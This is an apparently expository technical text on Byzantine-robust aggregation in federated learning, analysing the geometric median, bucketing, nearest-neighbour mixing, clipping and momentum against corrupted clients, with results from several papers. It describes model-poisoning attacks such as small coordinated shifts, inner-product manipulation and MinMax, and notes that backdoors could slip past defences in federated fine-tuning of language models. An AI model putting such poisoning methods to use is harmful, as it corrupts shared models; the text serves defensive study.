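Median of means needs a different way of grouping clients when they hold different amounts of data, because Chen and colleagues' theorem assumes roughly equal amounts. Pillutla and colleagues sketch a batching scheme that counts every client in a batch equally. If the largest and smallest clients in the Shakespeare dataset are averaged with equal weight, the resulting gradient is as noisy as one computed from 360 examples, although the two clients hold 70,690 examples together.

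The server should instead weight clients by size within each batch and form batches with similar totals. The batch averages are then about equally noisy, so an unweighted median of them is appropriate. The largest client limits the number of equal batches. The Shakespeare data can be split into at most 31, each with about 71,000 examples, which is enough to tolerate 15 corrupted clients. The server can use more batches if it gives each very large client its own batch, though those batches will hold more data than the others.

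When the number of batches is fixed in advance, an attacker gains very little by reporting a false data size. A client that claims 10 million examples gets its own batch and one vote out of $k$, but any corrupted client can already spoil one batch. The drawback is that tiny clients become as dangerous as large ones. With 31 batches, sixteen corrupted clients in different batches are enough to control the result, and the 16 smallest Shakespeare clients hold less than 1% of the data.

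## Honest clients whose data differ

Even with fair weights and no attacker, the geometric median can differ from the average the server wants. Suppose 60% of the clients send 0 and 40% send 1. The mean is 0.4 and the geometric median is 0. The median would still be 0 if the 40% sent 1,000, so the minority's data has no influence on the model.

### More data does not remove the bias

Suppose each client's error is $(\theta-a)^2/2$, with $a=0$ for the majority and $a=1$ for the minority, so its gradient is $\theta-a$. Training with the mean ends at $\theta=0.4$, which minimizes the average error. The median returns the majority's gradient in every round, so $\theta$ goes to 0. More rounds don't correct this, and neither do more samples per client, which make each gradient more exact but leave the two groups' gradients just as far apart.

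Drawing more clients per round can make the bias worse. If the server draws ten clients per round from a large population with this 60/40 split, the minority outnumbers the majority in 17% of rounds and ties with it in 20%. With small steps, and the midpoint as the median in a tie, $\theta$ settles around 0.27. With 100 clients per round, the minority rarely ties or outnumbers the majority, and $\theta$ settles around 0.02.

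A group of clients that send the same vector can determine the geometric median even if they make up less than half of all clients. Suppose that 42 of 100 clients send the same vector, and the other 58 vectors all differ from it, and from one another, by the same distance. The unit vectors pointing from the group's vector to the other 58 add up to a vector of length 41.4. Because this is less than 42, the group's vector is the exact geometric median by Vardi and Zhang's rule.

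Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured the bias on handwritten digits with 20 clients and no attackers. They made each digit rarer than the one before and gave different clients different digits. The plain average reached 98.8% accuracy and the geometric median 82.6%. When all clients had similar data, the geometric median reached 98.6%. Karimireddy and colleagues explain that the robust rules had learned only the two or three most common digits. A model that recognizes only three of the ten digits would score at most 30% on a balanced test, so the test images must have been skewed too, and the 82.6% overstates how well the model did on rare digits. The 16.2-point loss is far larger than the 1.4 points that RFA lost without corruption on EMNIST, where each client was a writer with many different characters.

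### A rare client looks like a corrupted one

Some of this error is unavoidable if the server must also tolerate corrupted clients. Suppose that 90 clients send 0 and 10 send 1. The server should return 0.1 if all the clients are honest and 0 if the 10 are corrupted. It receives the same numbers in both cases, so it returns the same result, and its errors in the two cases add up to at least 0.1. The mean returns 0.1, which is wrong only if the 10 are corrupted, and the median returns 0, which is wrong only if they are honest. Other rules can divide the error differently.

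In the honest case, the typical (root-mean-square) distance of an update from the mean is $\zeta=0.3$, so one of the two errors is at least $0.05=\zeta/6$. For a general corrupted share $\alpha$, the same argument gives a squared error of at least

$$\frac{\alpha}{4(1-\alpha)}\,\zeta^2 .$$

Karimireddy and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order, $\alpha\zeta^2$, on the squared gradient norm at the model that any training algorithm returns. The bound doesn't depend on how many gradients the algorithm computes.

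The geometric median does much worse than this when few clients are corrupted. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, rate a rule by a coefficient $\kappa$. The squared distance of its output from the honest mean must be at most $\kappa$ times the average squared distance of an honest update from that mean. In these terms, Chen, Zhang and Huang's lower bound for a server that knows $q$ is $\kappa\ge q/(n-2q)$, which goes to zero with the corrupted share. For the geometric median, Allouah and colleagues find, up to a constant factor,

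$$\kappa=\Big(1+\frac{q}{n-2q}\Big)^2 ,$$

which never falls below 1. The sharper triangle-inequality bound derived earlier shows that the constant factor can be 1.

With one corrupted client among 100, no rule can guarantee an error below 0.10 typical honest distances, and the geometric median guarantees at most 1.01. That guarantee is close to tight, since the median misses the mean by 0.98 typical distances in the 51-to-49 vote. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* gives a bound of 0.25 for the trimmed mean with one corrupted client among 100. In the 60/40 example, a trimmed mean set up for ten corrupted clients out of 100 returns 0.375.

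When honest clients hold different data, training can also survive only a smaller share of corrupted clients. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) allows the squared differences between honest gradients to grow as $G^2+B^2\|\nabla F\|^2$, where $\nabla F$ is the average honest gradient. No algorithm can then guarantee a result unless the corrupted share is below $1/(2+B^2)$. This limit is the usual one half when $B=0$, one third when $B=1$, and one sixth when $B=2$.

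### When the error can vanish

Zuo, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning Robust to Byzantine Attacks*, claim a "zero optimality gap" for the geometric median of locally trained models. They prove that it converges to the best model at a linear rate as long as fewer than half of the clients are corrupted. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because their assumptions exclude the differences between honest clients' data that the bound depends on.

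They assume that every client's expected gradient equals the gradient of the shared objective. This fails in the 60/40 example, where the clients' gradients are $\theta$ and $\theta-1$ while the shared one is $\theta-0.4$. They also assume that the noise in a gradient shrinks in proportion to the gradient and disappears at the best model. Together with strong convexity, this means that a single honest client training alone would reach the best model, so the median only has to preserve that convergence.

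The theorem also needs many local steps. Each round multiplies the bound on the squared distance by $C^2\gamma^K$, where $C=2(1-\alpha)/(1-2\alpha)$, $K$ is the number of local steps and $\gamma<1$ is the shrinkage per step. At $\alpha=0.25$, $C^2$ is 9. If the curvature varies tenfold between directions and the noise is as large as the gradient, the best step size gives $\gamma=0.995$, and a client needs about 440 steps per round before the bound shrinks. Clients in the paper's experiments took six or eight steps per round.

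Karimireddy and colleagues reach a vanishing error under a weaker assumption, that honest gradients differ by at most a limited multiple of the average gradient. The differences therefore disappear at the best model. This is the case $G=0$ in the bound above, which describes an over-parameterised model, one large enough to fit every client's data at once. Honest clients agree more as training goes on, so it becomes harder for an attacker to pass off a harmful update as ordinary variation between clients.

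Karimireddy and colleagues think this usually holds in practice. It is plausible for correctly labelled photographs, because one large network can classify them all correctly. It is doubtful for a keyboard, because two groups of people may type different words after the same phrase, and no single prediction suits both. The theorem also covers only mild differences, $B^2<1/(60c\alpha)$, where $c$ is the rule's error constant. Even with $c=1$ and a tenth of the clients corrupted, $B^2$ must stay below 1/6.

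### One client can move the median across the gap

When honest clients split into two nearly equal groups, the median becomes unstable. If 51 of 101 clients send 0 and 50 send 1, the median is 0. If one client changes from 0 to 1, the median jumps to 1, while the mean moves by 1/101. If the server samples a new set of clients each round, the median would jump between the groups as the majority changes.

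Attackers can create this situation when the honest clients are less evenly divided. If 20 of the 101 clients are corrupted and the honest ones split 50 to 31, the 20 can join the smaller group and give it a 51 to 50 majority. A single honest client then again determines which end of the gap the aggregate falls on.

Because of such a jump, the geometric median has a sensitivity of $2C$ when updates have norm at most $C$, compared with $2C/n$ for the mean. Differential privacy requires enough noise to cover this worst case in every round, even if the clients' actual updates are far from a tie.

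In *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, the noise in each coordinate is $2\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}/\epsilon$ times the sensitivity, where $T$ is the number of rounds and smaller values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger privacy. For 800 rounds, $\delta=10^{-4}$ and $\epsilon=8$, the factor is about 30. With 1,000 clients, the mean needs noise of about $0.06C$ per coordinate and the geometric median about $61C$, where $C$ is the length of the longest possible update. The paper's method blends each round's result with the previous one, which cuts both figures to 15%, but $9C$ is still far too much noise to be usable. The trimmed mean's sensitivity is $2C/(n-2q)$ for $n$ clients, $q$ of them corrupted, so with 250 corrupted clients it needs 500 times less noise than the geometric median.

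Experiments in the same paper support this. The researchers trained digit and clothing classifiers with 1,000 clients, 250 of them corrupted, and gave each client images from only two of the ten classes. Under differential privacy, the geometric median did not reach a useful accuracy. Of the rules compatible with the method, only the trimmed mean and centred clipping (which shortens each update's difference from the previous aggregate before averaging) did.

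### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is bucketing, which is median of means with random batches of $s$ clients that the server redraws every round. Here, the batches serve to mix clients with different data.

In the 60/40 example with 100 clients, pairing them at random gives about 18 pairs that average 0, 24 that average 0.5 and 8 that average 1. The median moves from 0 to 0.5, and its error falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

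Karimireddy and colleagues prove that bucketing divides the expected squared distance between two honest inputs by $s$ and multiplies the corrupted share $\alpha$ by at most $s$. If the server picks the largest $s$ that $\alpha$ allows, the expected squared error of the geometric median is of order $\alpha\zeta^2$, which matches the lower bound. But the server has to know $\alpha$ to choose this $s$. Their guarantee of an exact average when no client is corrupted holds because $s$ can then be as large as $n$, which makes the rule the plain mean.

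In the test with rare digits and no attackers, buckets of two raised the geometric median's accuracy from 82.6% to 97.3%. They also helped against the *mimic* attack, in which all corrupted clients send a copy of one honest client's update. With five corrupted clients among 25 and each honest client holding only a digit or two, buckets of two raised the geometric median's accuracy from 78.9% to 91.2%, while the plain average reached 92.7%.

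The geometric median did worse than the mean here because it moves towards a cluster of identical updates and then weights nearby updates more heavily. If 20 honest updates are all equally far apart, each should carry 5% of the weight. When five attackers copy one of them, that update gets 24% of the weight in the mean and 32% in the geometric median.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing reduces the differences only on average over the random shuffles, and that it weakens the worst-case guarantee. Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, is deterministic. The server replaces each update with the average of the $n-q$ updates closest to it, including itself, and takes the median of the $n$ results.

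A corrupted update can enter an honest client's average only by displacing an honest update that is at least as far from that client's own, so the differences among honest clients limit its influence. The number of inputs stays at $n$, so the corrupted share doesn't rise, and the method works for any $q < n/2$.

In the 60/40 example with $q=10$, a client at 0 averages the 60 zeros with 30 of the ones and gets 0.33. A client at 1 averages the 40 ones with 50 of the zeros and gets 0.44. Mixing shrinks the gap from 1 to $q/(n-q)=0.11$, so a larger $q$ leaves a larger gap.

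| Step before the median, 100 clients | Inputs to the median | Median (the mean is 0.4) | Corrupted clients always tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 1 | 0 | 49 |
| Random buckets of 2 | 0, 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 | 24 |
| Random buckets of 10 | ten values around 0.4 | about 0.4 | 4 |
| Mixing, $q=4$ | 0.375 and 0.42 | 0.375 | 4 |
| Mixing, $q=10$ | 0.33 and 0.44 | 0.33 | 10 |
| Mixing, $q=40$ | 0 and 0.67 | 0 | 40 |

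The last row repeats the two-case argument. A server designed to tolerate 40 corrupted clients must allow for the whole minority being corrupted.

Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing changes a rule's coefficient $\kappa$ to at most $\frac{8q}{n-q}(\kappa+1)$. With one corrupted client among 100, this lowers the geometric median's guaranteed error from 1.01 to 0.40 times the typical honest distance. But the constant 8 is loose, and when more than about 6% of clients are corrupted, the bound is weaker than the median's guarantee without mixing.

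Their experiments used more corruption than that. They trained a digit classifier with 17 clients, four of them corrupted, on very unlike data. Without corrupted clients, the plain average reached 98.0%. The geometric median reached the following accuracy, measured at the best point of each run:

| What the corrupted clients send | Median alone | Bucketing first | Mixing first |
|---|---|---|---|
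| The honest mean, shifted by a little less than the honest spread | 92.0% | 39.8% | 81.3% |
| A reversed multiple of the honest mean | 65.6% | 44.7% | 75.3% |
| Updates trained on flipped labels | 93.9% | 96.2% | 94.2% |
| Their own update with its sign reversed | 57.9% | 91.3% | 86.3% |
| Copies of one honest update | 96.9% | 97.7% | 97.2% |

Mixing has the best worst-case result, 75.3%, although it is best against only one of the five attacks. The median alone did better against the small shift. Bucketing could help only a little in this test, because two is the only usable bucket size with four corrupted clients among 17. That leaves nine buckets, of which up to four contain a corrupted client. Bucketing therefore reduces the differences between honest inputs by a factor of 1.4, but it raises the corrupted share from 24% to as much as 44%, close to the point where the median fails.

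The results therefore support bucketing when corruption is rare and mixing otherwise. Mixing takes more computation, because the server must compute the distance between every pair of updates. It also requires access to the individual updates, whereas bucketing is compatible with secure aggregation.

### Clipping before the median

Clipping shortens every update longer than some threshold to that length. Allouah and colleagues (2025) prove that no rule keeps any finite $\kappa$ if the threshold is fixed. For example, if the threshold is 2 and all honest clients send the same vector of length 10, the result is off by 8 even though the honest updates don't differ. Fixed thresholds were also fragile in tests with the trimmed mean, where the best threshold for three adversarial clients among 15 gave less than 50% accuracy with four.

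Their adaptive version sets the threshold from the updates themselves. The server shortens the $k$ longest updates to the length of the next longest, with $k=\lfloor 2q(n-q)/n\rfloor$. With 100 clients and $q=10$, it shortens the 18 longest. Since $k$ is at least $q$, no update is then longer than the longest honest one. The coefficient $\kappa$ grows by at most $2q/(n-2q)$, so the geometric median's guaranteed error in this example rises from 1.13 to 1.23 typical honest distances. The method still tolerates any $q$ below half of the clients.

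Adaptive clipping does not reduce the bias in the 60/40 example. The 18 longest updates and the next longest all have length 1, so clipping leaves them unchanged. Clipping also adds little protection to an exact geometric median, because a distant update already pulls on it no harder than a near one. Clipping helps more with a solver that runs three Weiszfeld iterations from the mean, because that solver's error grows in proportion to the attacker's distance. After clipping, that distance is at most twice the length of the longest honest update.

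Allouah and colleagues tested clipping with nearest-neighbour mixing, including mixing followed by the geometric median. They report that clipping improved worst-case accuracy most when clients' data differed greatly and many clients were adversarial. Clipping can also beat the lower bound for differing data if the honest gradients are short at the starting model, because it then keeps attackers' gradients short too.

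### Personal model parts

Personal model parts remove some of the disagreement before clients compute their updates, whereas bucketing and mixing blend the updates afterwards. In the 60/40 example, suppose each client predicts with $\theta+p_i$, where $p_i$ stays on the device. If the minority's clients learn $p_i=1$ and the others learn $p_i=0$, all clients send the same gradient for $\theta$, so the median no longer favours the majority.

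The breakdown point stays at one half, and the server does not need to estimate $q$ or see individual updates. In RFA's test on EMNIST, the gain was about two thirds of the damage from corrupted data, but its size depends on how much of the clients' disagreement the personal part of the model can account for. If clients disagree about parameters that they must share, the median of those parameters still favors the majority.

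## Noise and attacks over many training rounds

Bucketing, mixing and clipping limit the error of a single aggregation. Training repeats the aggregation hundreds or thousands of times, so an error that is harmless in one round can ruin the model if it points in the same direction every round.

### How small errors add up

Suppose the model's loss along one direction in parameter space has curvature $L$ and is lowest at $\theta=0$, and every aggregate misses the true gradient by the same amount $s$. Each round with step size $\eta$ then moves $\theta$ by $-\eta(L\theta+s)$, and the model drifts until the slope cancels the error, at a distance of $s/L$ from the minimum. If the errors have size $s$ but a random sign in each round, they mostly cancel, and for small steps the model stays within a typical distance of $s\sqrt{\eta/(2L)}$. At $\eta L=0.01$, the constant error moves the model about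 14 times as far from the minimum as the random one.

In a flat direction of the loss, no gradient corrects the errors, so they accumulate. With step size $\eta$ and an error of size $s$ in each round, 1,000 rounds move the model by $1{,}000\,\eta s$ if the error is constant and by about $32\,\eta s$ if it varies randomly between rounds.

In the earlier example with a million parameters and 10 of 100 clients corrupted, the attack's shift of $112\,\sigma$ is about as large as the noise from honest clients in a single round, $100\,\sigma$. Averaging over 100 rounds reduces this noise to about $10\,\sigma$ if clients draw fresh data each time, but the attack's shift remains $112\,\sigma$.

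### Attacks inside the honest spread

The early robust rules targeted corrupted updates that lie far from the others. In 2019, Gilad Baruch, Moran Baruch and Yoav Goldberg showed in *A Little Is Enough* that an attack can succeed with updates that stay close to the others. Their corrupted clients take the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate across honest gradients, and all send the mean shifted by a small multiple $z$ of the standard deviation. Each coordinate looks ordinary, but the attackers choose the sign of every shift and repeat it in every round. Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues (2024) point out in *FedSECA* that the attackers can estimate the mean and standard deviation from their own data.

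With $z=1$, the corrupted vector lies exactly as far from the honest mean as a typical honest update. The balance condition gives the resulting shift, if the honest updates deviate from their mean in directions perpendicular to the attack:

| Corrupted share $\alpha$ | Shift of the plain mean | Shift of the exact geometric median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.89 |

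The unit is the typical distance of an honest update from the honest mean. The median's disadvantage is slight when a tenth of the clients are corrupted, but it grows steeply as that share increases.

In 2020, Cong Xie, Oluwasanmi Koyejo and Indranil Gupta described an even simpler attack, *inner product manipulation*, in which the corrupted clients send a small negative multiple of the honest mean. Suppose two of seven clients send $-1.3$ times the honest mean $\bar u$. The plain average is then $0.34\,\bar u$, which is shorter than $\bar u$ but points in the same direction. But if $\bar u$ is shorter than about a fifth of the typical honest deviation from it, the geometric median is the corrupted vector, and the server adopts $-1.3\,\bar u$, which points in the opposite direction.

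The MinMax attack (2021) adjusts its strength in every round based on the honest updates and, in some versions, the server's aggregation rule. PoisonedFL (2024) keeps the malicious updates consistent across rounds, so their effects add up instead of cancelling out.

### Reducing the honest noise

The shifts above are proportional to the spread of the honest updates, so attackers have less room when honest clients agree. Larger batches achieve this at the price of more computation. *Worker momentum* reuses gradients that the clients have already computed. Each client keeps a running average

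$$v_i\leftarrow\mu v_i+(1-\mu)g_i$$

of its gradients $g_i$ and sends $v_i$ to the server, which takes the geometric median of these vectors.

If the noise is independent from round to round, averaging multiplies it by $\sqrt{(1-\mu)/(1+\mu)}$. For the common choice $\mu=0.9$, this factor is 0.23, the same as for a batch 19 times as large. The attackers' shift in the example above falls from $112\,\sigma$ to about $26\,\sigma$. Over the whole training run, honest noise affects the model about as much as before, because each gradient still enters with a total weight of one, spread over several rounds. Momentum only reduces the differences between clients within a round, which attackers use to hide their shift. However, the averaged gradients are nine rounds old on average, so they lag behind if the model moves quickly.

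Momentum also reduces a bias that exists without any attacker. Suppose each of 100 honest clients sends 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, so the true gradient is 1. The median is 0 in almost every round, so training never starts. With $\mu=0.9$, the median of the running averages is about 0.9, and with $\mu=0.99$ it is about 0.99.

A rule that looks only at the current round cannot fix this, because ten clients that send 10 could also be corrupted. The two cases differ over many rounds, because an honest client sends 10 only occasionally. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi generalised this argument in 2021. Bolatov and colleagues summarise the result as showing that aggregation rules that ignore which client sent which vector cannot guarantee convergence without additional structure.

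*Variance reduction* removes sampling noise in another way. In SAGA, a standard method of this type, each client stores the latest gradient it computed for each of its samples. It then picks a sample at random, computes that sample's new gradient, subtracts the stored one and adds the average of all stored gradients. On average, the result equals the client's full gradient. Once the model settles, the new and stored gradients nearly cancel, so the client sends almost exactly its full gradient.

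In 2020, Zhaoxian Wu, Qing Ling, Tianyi Chen and Georgios Giannakis introduced Byrd-SAGA, which combines SAGA with the geometric median. If the error function is strongly convex, its gradients change at a limited rate, and the corrupted share is below one half, the model converges at a linear rate to a neighbourhood of the best model. The size of that neighbourhood depends on the solver's error and on how much the honest clients' full gradients differ, multiplied by the geometric median's robustness constant. Without SAGA's variance reduction, the bound for the geometric median has another term for the sampling noise inside each client.

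The proof does not cover neural networks, and storing their gradients would take a lot of memory. A client with 600 images and the digit-recognition network of 1,663,370 parameters would have to store about 4 GB of gradients, while momentum needs only one extra vector per client.

Both techniques rely on clients taking part often enough for their history to be useful. Sampling can also produce rounds in which half or more of the clients are corrupted. This happens in about 14 of every 1,000 rounds if the server draws 20 clients at a time from a large population that is one quarter corrupted. Malinovskii proves that training can be robust under partial participation if the system clips gradient *differences*. When the model has moved only a little since the last round, an honest gradient has changed only a little too, so a tight limit on the change reduces the damage from a bad round with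 little loss of accuracy.

### A convergence theorem with momentum

The theorem of Bolatov and colleagues covers worker momentum combined with any rule that has a finite robustness coefficient $\kappa$, including the geometric median. It does not require convexity, and it relaxes the usual smoothness assumption that the gradient changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. The theorem allows this multiple to be $L_0+L_1\|\nabla F\|$, so the curvature can grow with the length of the gradient. The function $\|\theta\|^4$ satisfies this weaker condition but not the usual one.

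When the curvature has no fixed limit, a long gradient can cause a step that overshoots badly. The server therefore divides the aggregate $v$ by its length and always moves the model by exactly $\gamma$. This also caps what attackers can do in one round, although they may still turn the step in the wrong direction. The key inequality of the proof is

$$F(\theta_{t+1})\le F(\theta_t)-\gamma\|\nabla F(\theta_t)\|+2\gamma\,\|v-\nabla F(\theta_t)\|+O(\gamma^2).$$

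The guarantee of progress holds only while the aggregate's error is less than half the length of the gradient. An attacker can void the guarantee by keeping the error above that level, without reversing the gradient.

The theorem assumes that honest gradients are correct on average and have bounded noise, and $\zeta$ again bounds how much the clients' true gradients differ. For a run of $T$ rounds, it sets $1-\mu=1/\sqrt T$ and $\gamma$ proportional to $T^{-3/4}$. The smallest expected gradient length over the run is then at most the floor of $4\kappa\zeta$ plus a term that shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$. Reducing that term tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

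In the notation used here, the sampling noise contributes

$$\Big(\frac{2}{\sqrt{n-q}}+4\kappa\Big)\frac{\sigma\sqrt d}{T^{1/4}} .$$

For 20 clients with three corrupted, $\kappa$ is 2.43, and the bracket is $0.5+9.7$. Nearly all of this noise term comes from the extra influence that noise gives the attackers. That part also vanishes as $T$ grows, because the momentum parameter approaches 1. The floor of $9.7\,\zeta$ remains, because averaging each client's gradients over time does not remove the differences between clients' data. Yi-Rui Yang, Chang-Wei Shi and Wu-Jun Li proved the same rate in 2024 under ordinary smoothness for clients with identically distributed data, where the floor is zero.

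Bolatov and colleagues also let the server apply nearest-neighbour mixing before the median, and prove a new coefficient of $(8\kappa+4)\frac{q}{n-q}C$, where $C\ge1$ measures how far the farthest honest update is from the honest mean, relative to the average distance. Even with $C=1$, this is smaller than the median's own $\kappa$ only if fewer than about 9% of the clients are corrupted. When 15% are corrupted, the coefficient rises from 2.43 without mixing to at least 4.1 with it, so the theorem does not justify the mixing they used in their tests.

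### More local steps per round

A client can also average out noise by training longer before it sends its update. This saves communication, but it makes the honest clients' updates larger and moves them farther apart.

Suppose that client $i$'s error is $L(\theta-a_i)^2/2$, with its own best value $a_i$. After $K$ exact local steps of size $\eta$, its update is

$$u_i=c\,(a_i-\theta),\qquad c=1-(1-\eta L)^K .$$

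Two clients whose best values are 1 apart therefore send updates that are $c$ apart. At $\eta L=0.1$, this gap is 0.1 after one step, 0.65 after ten and 0.99 after fifty. An attacker that keeps its updates within this spread can shift one round's result about ten times as far when clients take fifty steps as when they take one.

But progress per round grows by the same factor. The honest updates scale with $c$, and so does their geometric median. If the attack scales in proportion, training in this example ends at the same model for any number of local steps. Sampling noise becomes smaller relative to progress because independent errors partly cancel. Ten short steps multiply progress by about 10 but noise by only about 3.2.

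When the clients' curvatures differ, taking several local steps per round biases plain averaging. Suppose one client's error is $\theta^2/2$ and the other's is $2(\theta-1)^2$. Their average is lowest at $\theta=0.8$. With a step size of 0.1, plain averaging ends at 0.80 after one local step per round, at 0.60 with ten, and near 0.5 with very many. A robust rule is designed to estimate the centre of the honest updates, so it has the same bias.

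Correction terms can remove the drift. Malinovskii's ProxSkip skips most of the communication and comes with a proof that local steps reduce the number of rounds needed, which had long been only an empirical observation. The number of rounds grows with the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature instead of with the ratio itself. For a ratio of 100, this means on the order of 10 rounds instead of 100. The proof assumes honest clients.

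### The geometric median as a baseline

Benjamin and colleagues give the most complete recent comparison. They run RFA with three Weiszfeld iterations and equal weights. Their CIFAR-10 test has five clients, two of them corrupted, and the data differ moderately between clients. The clients train a ResNet18 image classifier from scratch for 50 rounds, sending their models after each pass over their data. The table shows the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances the classes, averaged over the last five rounds. A model that puts every image in one class scores about 0.02.

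| What the corrupted clients do | Plain mean | RFA | Huber loss | FedSECA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing harmful | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Shift every coordinate by about one standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| Send $-1.3$ times the honest mean | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Move every parameter by 0.1 against the honest direction | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Train on flipped labels | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
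| Copy one honest client | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Send 10 times the honest mean | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| MinMax | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.78 |

RFA does better than the mean in four of the seven attacks but collapses in three. The balance condition predicts its failure against shifts of one standard deviation. At a corrupted share of 40%, the exact median moves 0.89 times the typical honest distance, while the mean moves only 0.40. Three solver iterations starting from the mean would stop at 0.68, so a more accurate solver would make this case worse.

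A better solver probably would have helped in the second test. Seven clients, two of them corrupted, fine-tune a pre-trained model on EuroSAT satellite images. Against the attack that moves every parameter by 0.1, RFA scores 0.01. The Huber-loss rule of Zhao and colleagues uses the same kind of weighted averaging, with a floor of 0.2 and up to 100 iterations, but scores 0.78. Against tenfold scaling, RFA scores 0.14 and the Huber-loss rule scores 0.96.

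The size of the updates may explain this. EuroSAT has 27,000 images, so an average client takes at most about 120 optimiser steps per round. With a learning rate of 0.00001, each parameter moves by roughly 0.0012 at most. The attackers' vectors are 0.1 away in every parameter. Three iterations starting from the mean would leave 2.5% of that distance, or 0.0025, which is about twice the largest honest movement. After 100 iterations, almost nothing would remain. The different floors may also matter, but the solver seems to have failed under a standard attack because it stopped too early.

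The inner-product attack reverses the ranking, so the plain mean outscores RFA. On EuroSAT, the mean scores 0.90 and RFA 0.70. On FedISIC, which contains skin images from six hospital sources, the mean scores 0.53 and RFA 0.29 with two corrupted clients. This fits the calculation in which the median equals the reversed vector while the mean still points in the right direction.

On FedISIC, RFA also scores lower than the mean without any attack, 0.67 against 0.77, because the clients' data differ. Averaged over all eight cases, RFA scores 0.59 on EuroSAT and 0.35 on FedISIC, against 0.60 and 0.44 for the mean. FedSECA, Benjamin and colleagues' own method, averages 0.95 and 0.52.

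FedSECA takes a vote among clients on the sign of each coordinate, giving more weight to clients that agree with most others. It then limits the size of each entry, drops the smallest 90% of each client's entries, and averages those that match the winning sign. It is less accurate than the mean when nobody attacks, scoring 0.51 on FedISIC against 0.77. It is also slow because it compares every pair of clients. With 256 clients, one aggregation of an 11-million-parameter model took over two hours on a CPU, compared with 49 seconds for RFA.

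RFA's weaknesses persist with larger groups of clients. In tests by Parsa and colleagues with 200 clients, it was competitive when few were corrupted but fell behind as the corrupted share rose to 40%. On handwritten digits, under an attack that combines two others, its accuracy dropped by more than 31% when the clients' data became more unequal, and bucketing did not prevent this. Their own method, FedLAW, which learns the clients' weights, stayed stable and beat the next-best defence by 3.6% under reversed gradients with 40% of clients corrupted. The parameter settings are in a supplement, so the main comparison does not show how much a truncated solver contributed to RFA's failures.

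Bolatov and colleagues tested whether normalised steps help when the server already uses momentum and a robust rule. Three of the 20 clients were corrupted, and the updates went through nearest-neighbour mixing followed by Krum, RFA or a coordinate-wise rule. They ran RFA with the smoothed Weiszfeld iteration but do not state the number of steps. They sorted the data by label before splitting it, so each client saw only one or two digits. When corrupted clients reversed their gradients, the normalised method reached about 86% accuracy, against 81.8% for momentum with a decaying step size and 76.5% to 78.8% with a constant one. Under flipped labels, all versions reached between 88% and 96%. For RFA under reversed gradients, a momentum of 0.9 to 0.99 consistently beat lower values, as expected from the noise argument.

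The comparison omits the plain average, which matters a lot for one attack. In the attack called Mimic, which differs from the copying attack of the same name, corrupted clients behave honestly for 50 rounds and then send $-2$ times the honest mean. With three of 20 clients corrupted, the plain average would be 0.55 times the honest mean. Normalising this average restores the full step in the right direction, so the attack would have no effect on an undefended server that normalises its steps. The experiment therefore shows little about how much the robust rules contribute.

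### Language models

Bolatov and colleagues also trained a small GPT with about 400,000 parameters to predict the next character in Shakespeare, with the same numbers of clients. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely characters the model is choosing between. With the normalised method, it fell from above 60 to between 10.1 and 10.7 under all attacks and rules. A model that predicts each character from only the previous one reaches roughly 12 on this text, so training made progress despite the attacks but had not got far.

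Fine-tuning large pre-trained models is a more recent use. In FedReFT, by Siddika and colleagues, the language model stays frozen and each client trains a few small matrices that adjust the model's internal activations. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models, a client sends about 2.1 million numbers. Each client blends the geometric median of the others' matrices with its own. FedReFT scored higher than FedAvg on common-sense questions (70.8% against 70.2%), arithmetic (17.2% against 15.4%) and the language-understanding benchmark GLUE (89.8% against 88.2%).

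These scores compare the whole method with FedAvg, so the gains may come from the blending instead of the median. Siddika and colleagues also compared the median with a mean of the other clients' matrices, and the median did better on all three groups of tasks. But the common-sense comparison had only three clients, so each received the median of two vectors. Any point between two vectors is a median of them, and Weiszfeld's method stays at their mean if it starts there. Any advantage of the median in that case must come from the solver's starting point or from chance.

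None of these tests included attackers, and Siddika and colleagues list adversarial clients as future work. With three clients, the median could not tolerate one corrupted client, because that client would supply half of the updates each of the others receives. With five clients, it could tolerate one. The blending may protect clients better than the median does. Each client tries eleven mixing proportions on its own validation data and keeps the best, and one option is to ignore the other clients. This would stop an attack that clearly worsens the model's results on that data, but it would not detect a backdoor that leaves ordinary answers unchanged.
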